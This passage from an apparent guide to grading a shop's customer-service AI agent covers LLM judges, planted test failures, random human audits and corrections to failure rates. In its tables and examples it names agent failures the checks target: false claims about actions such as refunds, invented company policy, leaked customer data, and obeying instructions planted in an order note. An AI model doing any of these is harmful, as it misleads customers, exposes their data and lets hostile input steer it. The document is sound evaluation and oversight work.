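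If a lower threshold raised Luna's recall from 0.9 to 0.95 and its false-alarm rate from 4% to 10%, the team would catch about three more failures a month. The additional Fable calls and reading would cost about $360. That would be worth spending to stop a leak of customers' addresses, but not to find clumsy wording.

### Reporting what nobody checked

Security scanners already distinguish a check that passed from one that never ran. Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) specified version 1.2 of XCCDF, a standard format for security checklists and their results. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner* lists "Pass", "Fail", "Error", "Not Checked" and "Unknown" as separate results for a rule in this format. Broadcom's *Compliance scanner ruleset results explained* also describes "Notselected", for a rule left out of the scan, and "Notapplicable".

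The shop can record each result as failed, passed or not checked. "Not checked" includes missing keys, blocked requests, verdicts in the wrong format, and cases where the judge couldn't decide. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" instead of guessing when it doesn't have enough information. The table shows how one night's results might look before anyone reviews the flags.

| Check | Grader | Failed | Passed | Not checked | Known failures caught |
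|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without an identity check | Fixed rule | 0 | 150 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Another customer's data shown | Luna | 0 | 143 | 7 | 20 of 20 |
| False claim about an action | Luna | 2 | 141 | 7 | 20 of 20 |
| Invented company policy | Luna | 3 | 140 | 7 | 14 of 20 |
| Obeying instructions in an order note | None at night | 0 | 0 | 150 | not tested |

With seven verdicts missing, the share of conversations that fail the check for false claims could be from 1.3% to 6%. If that difference could affect a decision, someone should read the seven transcripts.

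What happens when a key is missing depends on who is running the check and why:

- On an outside contributor's change, the scripted tests run and the tool marks the 20 real conversations as not checked. Someone on the team has to run them before accepting the change.
- On a developer's own machine, the tool prints a warning and continues.
- At night, the tool reports an error, because the scheduled job should have a key.
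- Before a release, the tool stops if any severe check has no working grader.

This lets developers work without a key but prevents them from releasing a version that nobody has tested for severe failures.

### Planting known failures

The last column of the table comes from 60 stored transcripts in which the team has planted a failure. A few more test the fixed rule, and those cost nothing to grade. To plant a failure, a developer copies a good transcript and changes one thing. For example, the developer might delete the call that issued a refund but keep the message telling the customer the money is on its way. Luna grades these transcripts every night, so the team can measure Luna's recall without waiting for real failures.

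Luna catches 54 of the 60 cases, or 90%. With a sample this small, its true recall on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The results by category are more useful than the average, because Luna catches all 20 cases in two of the categories but only 14 of the 20 invented policies, where its recall could be as low as 48%.

The team could respond by asking about invented policies in a separate call. Anthropic recommends grading each quality separately, but the prices above assume one call for all three. Separate calls would add about $61 a month for Luna, which is what it costs to read 12 transcripts. The team could then use the planted failures to check whether recall improved.

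The other 200 stored transcripts are acceptable conversations, which the team uses to measure Luna's false-alarm rate. They must come from a random sample of all traffic. If the team reused conversations that Luna had already passed, Luna would probably pass nearly all of them again and appear to raise almost no false alarms. Reading 200 random conversations is a one-time cost of about $1,000, and creating the planted failures also takes the team time.

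*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) recommends testing a judge on both random and difficult cases. It also suggests starting from what the system should not do, which is often easier to define than good behavior. For the shop, difficult cases could include a polite conversation with a small false promise near the end, or an otherwise correct refund that the agent sent to the wrong account.

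*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) covers a similar problem, in which researchers label text with a language model and need to know whether its labels have drifted. It recommends never editing a test set after building it, since edits make old and new results impossible to compare. The shop should put new cases in a new, numbered version and run both versions for a while. The shop should also decide in advance how large a drop in recall will stop a release. For example, it could stop a release if Luna misses three more cases of a severe kind than before.

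A few of the planted cases should test the software around the judge. The software should record both an empty verdict and a transcript too long for the judge as "not checked". If it records either as "passed", the team has found a bug that could hide real failures.

Planted failures cover only the kinds somebody has thought of, and they may be easier to catch than real ones. When someone finds a real failure that Luna passed, the team should add it to the next version of the set and, where possible, write a fixed rule to catch it.

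### Reading a random sample of passes

Each week, someone reads 25 randomly chosen conversations that ended with a pass, including any that Fable cleared. The reader gets them mixed with flagged ones and doesn't know which are which, because knowing that a judge passed a conversation could make the reader less careful.

Like cascades, human audits that concentrate on low-confidence outputs can miss confident mistakes, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). A random sample gives every pass the same chance of selection, however confident the grader was.

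After 12 weeks, people have read 300 passes. If they find no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate among passes below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit quickly becomes expensive because people have to read many more passes.

| Passes read without finding a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate among passes | Price of reading |
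|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $500 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $15,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $1.5 million |

These limits assume that readers recognize every failure. They also describe an average over the whole period, so weeks of good results could hide a recent decline.

Even with a limit of 0.1%, up to 20 failures a month could get through at this shop. The team might tolerate 20 wrong delivery dates, but not 20 leaked addresses. To show that leaks happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 passes, people would have to read 300,000 passes, which is 15 months of traffic. For failures this serious, the team has to rely on targeted tests and code that prevents the action.

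The audit won't find many of the ordinary misses either. In the earlier example, ten failures got through among 19,910 passes. Someone reading 100 passes a month would find one about every 20 months. The audit is much better at finding a common kind of failure that nobody predicted and both judges pass. If such a failure affects 3% of conversations, reading 100 passes gives the team a 95% chance of finding it within a month.

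Fable could grade 3,000 random passes for $114, but the result would depend on how well it catches failures that Luna missed. If its recall on those were 0.5 and people confirmed none of its flags, the limit would be 0.2%. The team can get a rough idea of that recall by giving Fable the six planted failures that Luna passed, but six cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Correcting a failure rate for the grader's errors

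A team that knows a judge's recall and false-alarm rate can use them to estimate the true failure rate from the share of outputs that the judge flags:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose Luna flags 12% of 1,000 varied test conversations for a wrong answer about delivery or returns. If Luna's recall is 0.9 and its false-alarm rate is 0.04, the estimated true rate is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.9 − 0.04), or 9.3%.

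The team's only estimates of these error rates come from its stored transcripts, so the rates are uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If Luna caught 54 of 60 known failures and flagged 8 of 200 acceptable transcripts, the interval runs from about 5% to 13%. More than half of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, so labeling more acceptable transcripts would narrow the interval more than adding planted failures.

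The interval assumes that Luna catches real failures at the same rate as planted ones. If its recall on real failures were only 0.6, the same 12% would imply a true rate of 14.3%, which is outside the interval.

A change in the agent can cause a worse error. If a new version were wrong twice as often, in 18% of conversations, but sounded so confident that Luna's recall dropped to 0.45, Luna would flag 11.4% of conversations, slightly fewer than before. Using the old recall, the team would calculate a failure rate of 8.6% and conclude that the agent had improved.

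*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example in which correcting a judge's scores made the error larger. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

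The correction failed because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The formula divides by the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate, which was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when it is low or varies between models.

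The shop should therefore label new transcripts whenever it changes the agent's model. It should also avoid using the formula for rare failures, because estimating their rate requires a very accurate false-alarm rate. The 200 stored transcripts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 4%, and using 2% would raise the estimated failure rate on live traffic from 0.3% to 2.6%.

Human labels are sometimes better used to estimate the rate directly than to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough for correction to beat direct estimation from the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

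### What to record

*LLJ Cards* contains 45 questions about how a team designed, tested and used a model judge. A small team is unlikely to answer all of them for every run, but it can answer the most important ones once and update the answers when something changes.

| Question from *LLJ Cards*, shortened | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| What do the criteria miss? | Rude or confusing replies, and anything that the transcript doesn't record |
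| Did the test set include hard cases? | Yes, 60 planted failures of three kinds |
| What does the evaluation cost? | About $1,990 a month, including $127 for judges |
| How often will the team test the judge again? | Every night for Luna and before each release for Fable |
| What harm could a wrong result cause? | Customers' data could leak for months without anyone noticing |

The first answer matters most because a team that automates its grading may start measuring only what a machine can score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns about this. NAAIMES is a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, that develops methods for testing AI. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves agents to other documents, but its advice about judges applies here too.

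NAAIMES recommends comparing automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends keeping logs from both the judge and the tested model, along with the model versions, prompts and settings. With those records, the shop can find out whether a sudden rise in failures came from the agent or the judge. It doesn't specify which steps a team with little money should take first.

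### Extra work, ignored warnings and shared mistakes

This default requires people to read 280 transcripts a month, which takes about 23 hours at five minutes each. A team with less time could drop the real conversations on each change, run 50 at night instead of 150, and make one release a month. If people then read 40 random passes and 20 flagged transcripts, the monthly cost falls to about $475 and the reading to five hours. Finding no failures in 40 passes can only put the failure rate among all passes below about 7%, but the audit would still reveal a very common failure that the judges had missed.

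The team shouldn't skip the reading altogether to save time. Drawing on their experience helping more than 50 companies, Husain and Shankar (2026) argue in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* that evaluation tools push teams toward generic metrics and full automation before anyone has looked at the data. The shop's developers can't plant realistic failures or write useful rules until they know how the agent fails.

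Developers may also learn to ignore the warnings. The shop can reduce this risk by letting very few results block their work: a forbidden action, a task that fails twice, a severe check with no working grader before a release, and a large drop in a judge's recall. Everything else goes into one morning summary. Each check that didn't run needs a named owner and a deadline for fixing it or turning it off. A check that is turned off should still be listed in the summary, as "Notselected" checks are in a security scan. It is still unclear how well developers would respond to the summary, so the shop should track how long checks go unrepaired.

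Fable will probably repeat some of Luna's mistakes, which is why people read the random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method that combines judges' labels with randomly selected human ones. In one simulation, all the judges failed in the same way on about 8% of the items. Its estimates remained valid because they relied on the random human audits, not on the judges' accuracy. Less accurate judges only reduce the number of human labels the method saves.

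That protects an estimate of the overall failure rate, but it doesn't help find a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. A fixed rule can help with some of these rare failures, because a program that compares two account numbers doesn't misread a transcript the way two language models might. The program can still be wrong if a log entry is missing or its author didn't consider a case, for example, and the team can plant failures to test for those mistakes too.
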